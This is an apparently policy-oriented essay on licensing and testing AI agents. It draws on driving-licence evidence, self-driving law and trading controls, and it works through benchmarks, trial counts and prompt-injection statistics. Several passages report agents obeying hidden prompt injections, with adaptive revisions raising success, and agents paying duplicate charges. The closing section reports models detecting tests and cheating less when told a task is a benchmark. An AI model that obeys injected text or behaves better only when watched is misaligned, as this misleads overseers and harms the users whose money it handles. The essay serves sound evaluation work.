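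Comparing licensed and unlicensed drivers doesn't show that getting a licence makes anyone safer. People who drive without one may be more reckless to begin with, and some lost theirs for drink-driving. California provides better evidence because it began to license unauthorised immigrants in 2015, and many of them were presumably driving already. Researchers compared counties where many people got the new licences with counties where few did. According to Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab, they found no significant change in total accidents per person or in the rate of fatal accidents in the first year, but hit-and-runs fell by 7–10%. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?* puts the reduction at about 4,000 hit-and-runs.

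The licences seem to have changed what drivers did after a crash more than how often they crashed, perhaps because a driver with a valid licence has less reason to flee. A small effect on crashes could have gone undetected in only one year. Still, a licence for agent providers might have a similar benefit even if its test were poor, because victims would know which firm to pursue.

Most suspended drivers keep driving, but Brar cites studies showing that they have fewer crashes and violations after losing their licences, because they drive less and more carefully to avoid the police. An agent would not become more careful if a regulator suspended it, although its owner might use it less.

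Impounding the car works better still. In an earlier California study that Brar describes, first offenders whose cars were impounded had 25% fewer later crashes than similar drivers who kept theirs, and repeat offenders had 38% fewer. The equivalent for an agent would be to cancel its payment credentials and write access, so that a suspension would not depend on the owner's cooperation.

### Training, testing and the DeKalb County trial

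The largest experiment on driver education took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, around 1980. Researchers randomly assigned 16,338 students to three groups of similar size (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*). One group got more than 70 hours of teaching, including simulators, a closed course and night driving. The second got about 20 hours, with one hour on the road, and was taught little more than the skills needed to pass the licence test. The third got no formal training.

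The intensive course did not reduce crashes. When researchers compared everyone assigned to each group, they found either no effect or more crashes among the trained students, who also got their licences sooner. Trained students did have fewer crashes per licensed driver in the first six months. But that comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, because students chose when to get a licence, and the untrained ones drove more once licensed. The minimal course did as well as the intensive one, which is hard to explain if the teaching caused the improvement.

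Smaller randomised trials in Australia and New Zealand found no difference in crashes either. Some non-randomised studies did find fewer crashes. After Denmark introduced a new compulsory course in 1986, crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% among older drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared 94,342 driving records and found 4.3% fewer collisions among Oregon teenagers who had taken driver education. However, cautious teenagers may be more likely to sign up for a course, which could easily explain such a small difference.

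A training requirement can reduce crashes without making drivers better, as happened in Louisiana. In 1993 the state began to require 26 hours of driver education for a licence at 15, but only six hours for those who waited until 16. The number of 15-year-olds with licences fell by about a third, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11–20%, but crashes per *licensed* 15-year-old rose. In terms of the formula *N* × *p* × *L*, the requirement reduced *N*, the amount of driving, while *p*, the risk for those who still drove, rose. A burdensome permit for agents could likewise reduce total losses by keeping people from using agents, without making the remaining agents safer.

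These studies are about courses, and students in every DeKalb group still had to pass the licence test. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied the test itself in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, following 136,643 people under 25 who took their first road test in Ohio in 2018. Each failed attempt before getting a licence was associated with an 11% higher crash rate in the first two months of driving and an 8% higher rate over the first year, after adjustment for age, neighbourhood income and education, and time with a learner's permit. The test therefore detected real differences in risk, but about 30% of applicants failed their first attempt and 95% got a licence anyway.

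Unlimited retakes would be a bigger problem for agents than for drivers. A person who fails usually practises before trying again, but a provider could resubmit an unchanged agent until it passed by chance. An agent with a one-in-five chance of passing each attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. An assessor would need to count the failures as well as the pass, and require evidence of a fix before each new attempt.

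### Graduated licensing

Under graduated licensing in the United States, teenagers first drive under supervision, then alone but with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally without restrictions. This is the closest match in driving to starting an agent with a low spending limit and raising it as its record improves.

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in a study whose abstract the State of Connecticut reproduces, compared fatal crashes across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer drivers in fatal crashes where a state restricted both night driving and passengers than where it restricted neither:

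| Driver's age | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 17 | 0.91 | 0.83–1.01 |
| 18 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.23 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 |
| 16–19 combined | 0.97 | 0.92–1.03 |

The study counted drivers involved in fatal crashes, not deaths, although people often summarise it as deaths falling at 16 and rising at 18. The rate was 26% lower at 16 and 12% higher at 18, with no clear change for teenagers overall. MDedge, a medical news site, reports the researchers' estimate that graduated programmes of all kinds were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds.

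A possible reason is that some teenagers wait until 18, when the restrictions no longer apply, and then start driving with little experience. In California the share of 16-year-olds getting a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2011). Masten suggested that having more 18-year-old novices might help explain the increase. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must complete 24 hours of classes, eight hours with a professional instructor and 50 hours of practice, and hold a permit for six months, but none of this is required from 18. Walshe and colleagues found 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers there in the first year among those licensed at 16 and 180 among those licensed at 18, which fits this explanation. But people who wait also differ in other ways, and drivers licensed at 21 to 24, who were also exempt, crashed at about the same rate as those licensed at 16.

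The evidence for graduated licensing as a whole is favourable but not conclusive. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, includes a review of 34 studies, which found fewer teenage crashes, and an older review of seven studies, which found no reduction. None of the evidence came from randomised trials.

An agent's spending limit should rise with the number of payments it has made correctly. Lifting the limit once a product had been on sale for a year would repeat the mistake of lifting restrictions on drivers when they turn 18, because an agent can be on sale for a year and make hardly any payments. A certificate should not lift the limit early either. The IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, notes that crash rates were higher in places that let driver education graduates leave graduated licensing early.

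### A driver's licence for people who use AI

One proposal would license users of advanced AI much as drivers are licensed. To use a system in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, people would have to take a course on ethics and safety, lasting perhaps five to twelve hours, and pass an exam. An international organisation such as ISO, which publishes technical standards, would set the requirements. Independent bodies would issue the licences, probably online, and companies offering the systems would have to check that their customers had one. Governments would audit the licensing bodies and the companies, and punish violations. A single licence would cover every system, with no background check. It might be permanent, although the proposal suggests an expiry date could be wise because AI changes so fast.

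The DeKalb results are discouraging for this idea, since 70 hours of specialised training did not produce safer drivers. The proposers concede that a licensed user's good behaviour does not guarantee that the AI will behave safely, and they worry that users would switch to services abroad. The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a shopping agent like Muse would probably fall outside it.

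In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that every licence rests on the threat of force, and that this alone was enough to reject the proposal. This argument would also rule out driving licences, so it will persuade few people who accept those. The critic's better point was that officials might misuse the power. The exam might test obedience to whatever rules a committee and its lobbyists had agreed on, and the licence might serve mainly to keep out business competitors. Driving licences offer some support for this worry, because a licence that people need in daily life is a convenient way to punish them for things unrelated to driving. Brar notes that California can suspend a driving licence for failing to pay child support or for a graffiti conviction.

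The critic also disliked the thought of China and Russia voting on what software people may use. National governments could avoid this by setting their own exams, but companies and users would then face different requirements in each country, which the proposers wanted to prevent.

### When software became the driver

Driverless cars forced lawmakers to decide what a licence means when no person is driving. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates permission for the vehicle from permission for whoever operates it.

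The government can authorise a vehicle if it passes the "self-driving test", meaning it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this, so a car could qualify for motorways but not for city streets. The principles for judging safety must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle also needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which remains responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job.

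Regulations can also require a licensed operator for journeys with no human ready to take over. The operator must detect and deal with problems on the way. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, using such a vehicle without a licensed operator's oversight is an offence. For example, the self-driving entity has to answer for a robotaxi whose software runs a red light, while the operator has to get the passengers out if the car breaks down in a tunnel.

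This division would suit businesses that use agents. The agent provider would be responsible for how the agent behaves, and the company using it to process supplier invoices would have to watch for duplicate payments and stop them. Consumer agents have no obvious operator. Meta runs Muse, but the only person who could have noticed a problem with the keyboard sale was Robb, and he did not know a sale was happening.

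The Act also covers how a car hands control back to a person. The car must issue a "transition demand" that gives the person enough time to respond, and must deal safely with the situation if they don't. An existing international regulation on automated lane keeping allows at least ten seconds. An agent can usually wait much longer, because delaying a payment rarely creates immediate danger. If Muse had asked Robb whether to accept the buyer's offer and waited for his reply, the worst likely result would have been a lost sale.

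*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, applies the British approach to AI agents. It argues that responsibility should move from users to developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control, just as the law protects the occupant of a self-driving car from blame for how the car drives. It acknowledges that cars do a narrower job than agents. This seriously limits licensing, because a regulator can list the types of road a car may use far more easily than the situations an agent may meet on the web.

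Most of the British system is not yet working. In July, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported that much of it still depended on further regulations. The government was also still consulting on the safety principles, and it cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act without them. Permits for driverless passenger services became available in May, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the city's first robotaxi service instead uses ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. If agents were exempt from needing a permit when a person approves their actions with a button, the permit could go unused in the same way.

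California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for self-driving cars in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment to the public. Companies need separate permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed every stage by August 2023, when the commission allowed it to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

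On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The staged permits had failed to reveal the fault in advance, but they let the DMV send the company back to an earlier stage without a court case.

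The stages remain in place, and enforcement has become more flexible. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, a ticket required a human driver. Rules the DMV proposed in 2025 would let it restrict a fleet's size, speed or operating area as an alternative to suspension. A regulator of AI agents would want similar options, such as stopping an agent from selling on Facebook Marketplace while letting it buy groceries.

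### One test, millions of copies

A driving test covers one person. If an examiner passes a bad driver, that driver may hurt someone, but other drivers do not acquire the same bad habits. An agent can run as millions of copies that share a model and its faults, so a mistaken approval affects every copy. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because any of them might have dragged a pedestrian in the same way.

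The difference can be enormous even if the average error rate is the same. In the earlier example, 2.5 million people have agents that each make one purchase a week, and one purchase in a thousand goes wrong. If the mistakes are independent, as they roughly would be for human shoppers, about 2,500 purchases go wrong each week, almost always between 2,350 and 2,650. If instead all the mistakes come from one fault, which appears only when a popular checkout page changes in a particular way, and this has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any week, the average is still 2,500 a week. But nothing goes wrong for years, and then 2.5 million purchases fail together, which at $200 each is $500 million in a week.

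Most real faults would fall between these extremes. If *N* copies each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between the failures of any two copies is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 50 when *ρ* is zero. It rises to about 7,900 with a correlation of only 0.01, and to about 79,000 with perfect correlation. A pass mark that limits *p* does not limit *ρ*, and a test that runs one copy at a time under normal conditions cannot measure *ρ*. Attackers increase the correlation, since a prompt injection that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

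Shared software also has advantages. A repair can reach every copy in a day. Testing one copy provides evidence about the rest, whereas testing one driver reveals nothing about other drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act makes use of this by letting the government authorise a whole type of vehicle at once. The government must describe the type so that its safety assessment applies equally to every vehicle covered.

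That condition would be hard to meet for agents. Two cars of the same model have the same brakes and sensors, but copies of Muse differ from user to user. The copies are similar enough that they can fail together, but a test of one may still miss a fault in another. A type approval would have to specify the model version, the tools and the most the agent could spend, and someone would have to decide which changes required a new test. Britain has not settled this even for cars. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asks the public when a software change should require reauthorisation.

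Suspending an agent is also harder than suspending a driver's licence, which inconveniences one household. Suspending Muse would affect more than 10 million people, some of them in the middle of a booking, so a regulator might hesitate to do it over a fault that had harmed only a few. The British Act lets the government suspend an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates, and a single traffic offence is sufficient grounds. But the Act also lets the government change the conditions of an authorisation and leave the rest in force.

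A staged release would limit the damage from faults that appear early. With 10,000 users each making one purchase a week, the checkout fault could cost at most $2 million a week. But a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing each week has a 99% chance of not appearing during a ten-week trial, and the full release would then expose everyone to it. The provider would still need a way to pause purchases for all copies when complaints or refunds jumped. At 2.5 million purchases a week, spread evenly, a pause within an hour would limit the loss to about 15,000 purchases, or $3 million.

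## Testing an agent and setting the pass mark

An assessor can put an AI agent through the same purchase or refund thousands of times in a simulated shop, where mistakes do no real harm. Researchers have built many such tests since 2025, and the best agents now make few errors on some of them. But most of these tests contain far too few trials to show that an agent is safe enough for millions of users, and an agent that handles ordinary work well may still obey a stranger's hidden instructions.

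### Agents in simulated shops and offices

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave each of 12 models a wallet and 80 tasks, such as buying share-price data and company filings to value a portfolio on a small budget. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in a real digital currency pegged to the dollar. Some sellers cheated by charging more than their listed price, demanding a second payment for something the agent had already bought, or delivering the wrong data. Software compared each charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

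Agents failed 175 of the 960 runs. In 119 of those failures, or about one in eight of all runs, they made a payment or budget error. The models differed greatly. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon made no payment or budget errors and failed only one task each. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, passed only two of the 26 tasks designed to trick the buyer. Across all models, agents paid 52 of the 108 demands for a second payment. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, refused all nine demands it received, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Because models from the same company can differ this much, a regulator could not safely approve them as a group.

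These results come from a single run of each task. BlockRun developed the benchmark and also operates the service the agents used to access their models.

The most informative test of how agents change records is in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The test's 507 tasks include refunds, hotel bookings, car insurance claims and requests for access to a bank's internal software. A simulated customer starts with an incomplete request and gives the missing facts only if the agent asks. Software then checks the database, and the agent passes only if it changed the right record correctly and changed nothing else.

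Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts, with 81% in retail and 50% on bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts in retail and 8% on car insurance. Because success rates vary this much between types of work, permission to issue refunds should not automatically extend to insurance claims.

Most of the failures behind this one-in-three failure rate were probably not dangerous. In 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures, the main problem was that it did not recover from a software error or an unsuccessful search, although it sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. The main problem was a wrong change to the database in only 2% of its failures, or about 0.7% of all attempts. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers gave each failure a single label. For Grok-4.3, the equivalent figure is 19%. A safety test should count wrong changes separately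 from unfinished tasks, because a customer whose refund never arrives can ask again, but one whose booking the agent has wrongly cancelled may lose the room.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction in 555 tasks on customer records. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to comply with the safety checks on 13 of the 165 tasks scored for compliance (8%). It led Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks overall, so the researchers ran the whole test twice more to see whether the order would hold.

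The assessor also has to record what the principal allowed. *APort Vault* (2026) tests 14 models in a simulated bank by replaying thousands of manipulative messages that people wrote for a public hacking contest. In one part of the test, 809 of 1,293 messages led all 14 models to request a payment. These requests were not failures, because the payments went to an approved recipient and the bank's rules permitted them.

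Negotiation is harder to score because a valid deal can still be a bad one. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents trade for 30 days. Each agent has a minimum price for the items it is selling and a maximum price for the items it wants. The researchers can switch 20 of the agents to a different model, then check the messages and sales for safety failures. Such a test could show whether an agent accepts less than its user's minimum, as Matt Robb's agent did with the keyboard.

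*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises earlier research in which negotiating agents overspent and made unreasonable deals. The paper itself studies agents that get a description of the customer but no explicit numerical limits. Real users often state no minimum, so a test that always supplied a price limit would miss the errors agents make when they have to guess one.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

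Language models are partly random, so an agent may do a task correctly once and fail it the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts two ways of scoring repeated runs. Pass@*k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. Pass@*k* suits tasks like programming, where someone can discard the bad drafts and keep a good one. For high-power actions, pass^*k* is the better measure, because a company can't send ten refunds and keep only the best.

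τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^*k*. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each τ-bench task has a customer with a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and a database that the agent can search and change. Errors can build up over a long conversation.

Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 was not far behind Claude Opus 5 in average success per attempt, at 57.4%, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of the tasks. Another open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and all 20 times on 11%.

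If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of succeeding on every attempt, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 3,500. It actually did so on nearly half of the tasks, because its failures were concentrated in particular ones. Someone writing the conditions of a permit could therefore allow the tasks that an agent always gets right and exclude the rest. Qwen's failures were scattered more widely, so excluding a few tasks would help less.

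*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing an agent over repeated runs and giving separate scores for qualities such as success, consistency and compliance with rules, with no overall grade. In a single grade, quick, polished work could make up for broken rules. The paper also recommends setting the minimum results before testing starts. Otherwise, an assessor who wants to approve an agent could set the pass marks just below its scores.

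### How many trials a pass mark needs

Suppose that an agent fails each trial with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

An assessor who sees no failures wants to know how high *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately

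3 / *n*.

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 payments therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The three models that made no money errors in 80 tasks could still make one in every 27 tasks, even if the tasks were a fair sample of real purchases.

Insisting on a perfect run also means rejecting many good agents. An agent that really fails once in 100,000 payments, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. The assessor can allow a failure or two if the test is longer:

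| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

The harder requirement is independence. An assessor would probably not write 30,000 different purchases. It would be quicker to write 300 scenarios and produce 100 variants of each by changing the names, prices and wording. But an agent that handles one variant of a scenario will probably handle the others, so each extra variant adds less evidence than a new scenario would. If each scenario has *m* variants and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, a standard approximation from survey statistics is

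effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*].

With 100 variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 30,000 trials are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. If the agent passes them all, the assessor can conclude that its failure rate is below about 1 in 900, not 1 in 10,000. Adding variants hardly helps, because even an unlimited number for each of the 300 scenarios would be equivalent to at most 3,000 independent trials. With 100 variants each, the assessor would need about 3,270 scenarios to get back to 1 in 10,000.

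The correlation may be higher than 0.1. Li and colleagues give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5's average. It would have been about 0.5 points if all 10,140 attempts had been independent, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between attempts at the same task. The attempts therefore gave about as much information as 600 independent ones. They repeated each task exactly, so results on reworded variants should be less correlated. But if the correlation were still 0.8, no failures on the 300 scenarios would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 125.

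A large company could afford to run the trials. Chen, Hsieh and Fu also set research tasks, on which GPT-6 Luna cost less than three cents per question and Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $2.21. At those prices, 30,000 trials would cost about $770 to $66,000. Writing thousands of realistic scenarios and deciding what counts as a correct result in each would probably cost more than running them.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how many payments the agent makes. The table assumes a household whose agent makes two payments a day, a product that makes 2.5 million, and a payment network that carries 500 million from agents:

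| Failure rate | Household | Product | Payment network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One wrong payment every 50 days | 25,000 a day | 5 million a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 16 months | 2,500 a day | 500,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 14 years | 250 a day | 50,000 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | One every 1,370 years | 2 or 3 a day | 500 a day |

Most households would accept an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but a payment network might not tolerate the resulting 50,000 disputes a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1 million takes about 3 million independent trials without an error. No one is likely to write that many test scenarios, so evidence for very low rates will have to come mostly from real use.

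### Why attacks need a separate measure

An ordinary mistake happens by chance, whereas an attacker looks for whatever makes the agent fail and keeps trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in third-party material such as web pages. Its predecessor resisted 96.23%. At the new rate, about one attack in 476 succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. The attempts can target different people. A malicious page read by a million agents with this failure rate would hijack about 2,100 of them. OpenAI trained the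 model against automated attacks of the kind it used in the test, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often.

Real attempts are not independent, so repeating them raises the success rate less than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks got through to the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some situations evidently resist every attack in the set.

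An agent that passes a test made of fixed attacks could still fail most of the time against an attacker who learns from each failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 prompt injections that a browser agent had met on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. When the researchers replayed injections from the collection unchanged against seven agents, the attacks succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. After software revised the same injections in response to each agent's behaviour, they succeeded on between 31% and 95%.

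The result also depends on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Attackers can also place injections in business documents. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65% of 3,000 injection trials on industrial documents succeeded. The rate was 63% in procurement, where an agent might go on to place an order.

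Newer models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test the card covered. Still, by the rule above, 129 scenarios without a successful attack show only that attacks would succeed in fewer than about 1 in 43 similar scenarios.

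Screening pages for injections before the agent reads them could help, but it may also block honest websites. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, the most accurate general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. An agent that stopped that often would annoy its user. A small detector that the researchers trained to find injections wrongly flagged 1–7%, depending on the page's format. The researchers also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but obeyed the same text while carrying out a task. The assessor should therefore test whether the agent resists injections during tasks, as well as whether it can identify them.

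Companies also measure attack success differently. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of all attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Gray Swan's 63% is instead the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. VentureBeat compared the leading companies' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score from its own test, and Google had published no injection results.

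A legal pass mark would have to specify how many attempts an attacker gets, which safeguards may be switched on and what tools the agent has. It could require, for example, that an attacker who gets 100 attempts, and may revise the attack after each one, succeeds in fewer than 1% of scenarios. Showing this would take about 300 independent scenarios in which all 100 attempts fail.

### Human parity, a fixed rate or a cap on losses

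The pass mark could require an agent to do at least as well as a person. Britain uses a similar standard for self-driving cars, and most people would find it fair. Testers would first have to choose which people to compare the agent with and measure how often they make the same mistakes. A careful bookkeeper would set a much higher standard than a distracted shopper. If bookkeepers sent one payment in 1,000 to the wrong place, an agent could show that it was no worse by completing 3,000 independent trials without making that mistake. But if it then made as many payments in an hour as a bookkeeper makes in a year, the same error rate would produce a year's worth of misdirected payments in that hour.

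A fixed rate, such as one unauthorised purchase in 10,000, avoids the comparison with people, but the score depends on which tasks the assessor chooses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 of Chen, Hsieh and Fu's budget tasks but only 7 of their 26 tasks designed to trick the buyer, an overall score of 64%. If the test had contained 99 budget tasks for every trick task, the same agent would have scored about 99%. A regulator would need to fix the mix of tasks in advance or, better, set a separate pass mark for each kind of task.

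A cap on expected loss accounts for how much each error costs, much as EU payment rules limit fraud as a share of the money paid. It also lets an agent with a low spending limit pass a shorter test. Suppose the rule allows an average loss of three cents per payment. An agent that can't spend more than $30 at a time needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and showing that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With a $300 limit, the rate must be below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials. This works only if the payment account enforces the limit, since the agent might ignore an instruction to stay below it.

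Money is an incomplete measure even for payments. In one of the tasks, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a company filing that the agent had already bought. Sonnet 5.5 paid and finished the task for a total of $0.013. Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and spent $0.022 in total. The benchmark passed Opus and failed Sonnet, although Sonnet spent less. This seems right, because dishonest sellers would soon learn to charge an agent like Sonnet twice, and for larger amounts.

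A sensible permit would probably use a loss cap for payments and fixed failure rates for contracts and changes to records, where losses are harder to price. It would also require a separate test for attacks in every case. These limits are hard to set now because outsiders know little about how often agents fail in real use. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registration scheme, with no pass mark, for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence which safety tests they had run and what they knew about the risks. A similar duty for agent providers could supply the evidence for a pass mark later, but it would let unsafe agents operate in the meantime.

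### Trading software and the Knight Capital loss

Financial regulators already require checks on software that can spend large sums without human approval. Under an EU regulation that has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially changing it. The firm must test it away from the live market and check that it works with the exchange's systems. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and it must keep working when markets are under stress. Firms also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months.

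The regulation requires the firm to limit what a new algorithm can do, including the value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and how many exchanges it can use, but sets no maximum error rate. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. Most of these measures would suit a company that uses agents to pay suppliers. It could test an agent on copies of old invoices, launch it with a low daily limit, and keep a way to cancel every pending payment at once.

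The American approach puts more weight on the connection to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted its market-access rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. These controls should work even if the software that sends the orders is faulty.

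Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, showed what can happen without effective controls. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, in the summer of 2012 a technician copied new trading code to only seven of the eight servers that needed it. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system used the same signal that had once switched the old program on.

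On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated the old program. The program no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders to the market. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old program there too. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

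The market-access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. Before trading opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million.

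A test of the new code alone might well have found nothing wrong, because the loss came from how Knight installed it. Likewise, a test of the coding agent alone might well have missed the payment key it found on an online shop's server. An assessor should therefore test the limits around an agent as well as the agent itself, for example by ordering it to exceed its spending cap and checking that the bank refuses, or by using the off-switch midway through a batch of payments.

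Trading is an easier case than most agent work. A simple program can compare an order's price and quantity with a limit, but a message such as "Yep, it's yours" contains neither. Trading firms also have compliance staff, while few people who use a shopping agent do.

### When a model recognises the test

All the calculations so far assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This may not be true of current models, which can often tell when they are being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

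Signs that models are aware of being tested have become stronger in later models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and cites an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, awareness of being in a test was connected to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card doesn't explain whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Forkast reports that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. A few days after publishing that model's system card, OpenAI expanded its warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

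A small experiment suggests that some agents may cheat much less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task that did not involve money.

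Running more trials would not correct for an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent makes one unauthorised payment per 1,000 tasks in real use, but recognises nine out of ten test tasks and makes no mistakes on those. Its measured rate will be 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. Running a million trials would make that measurement more precise, but no closer to the real rate.

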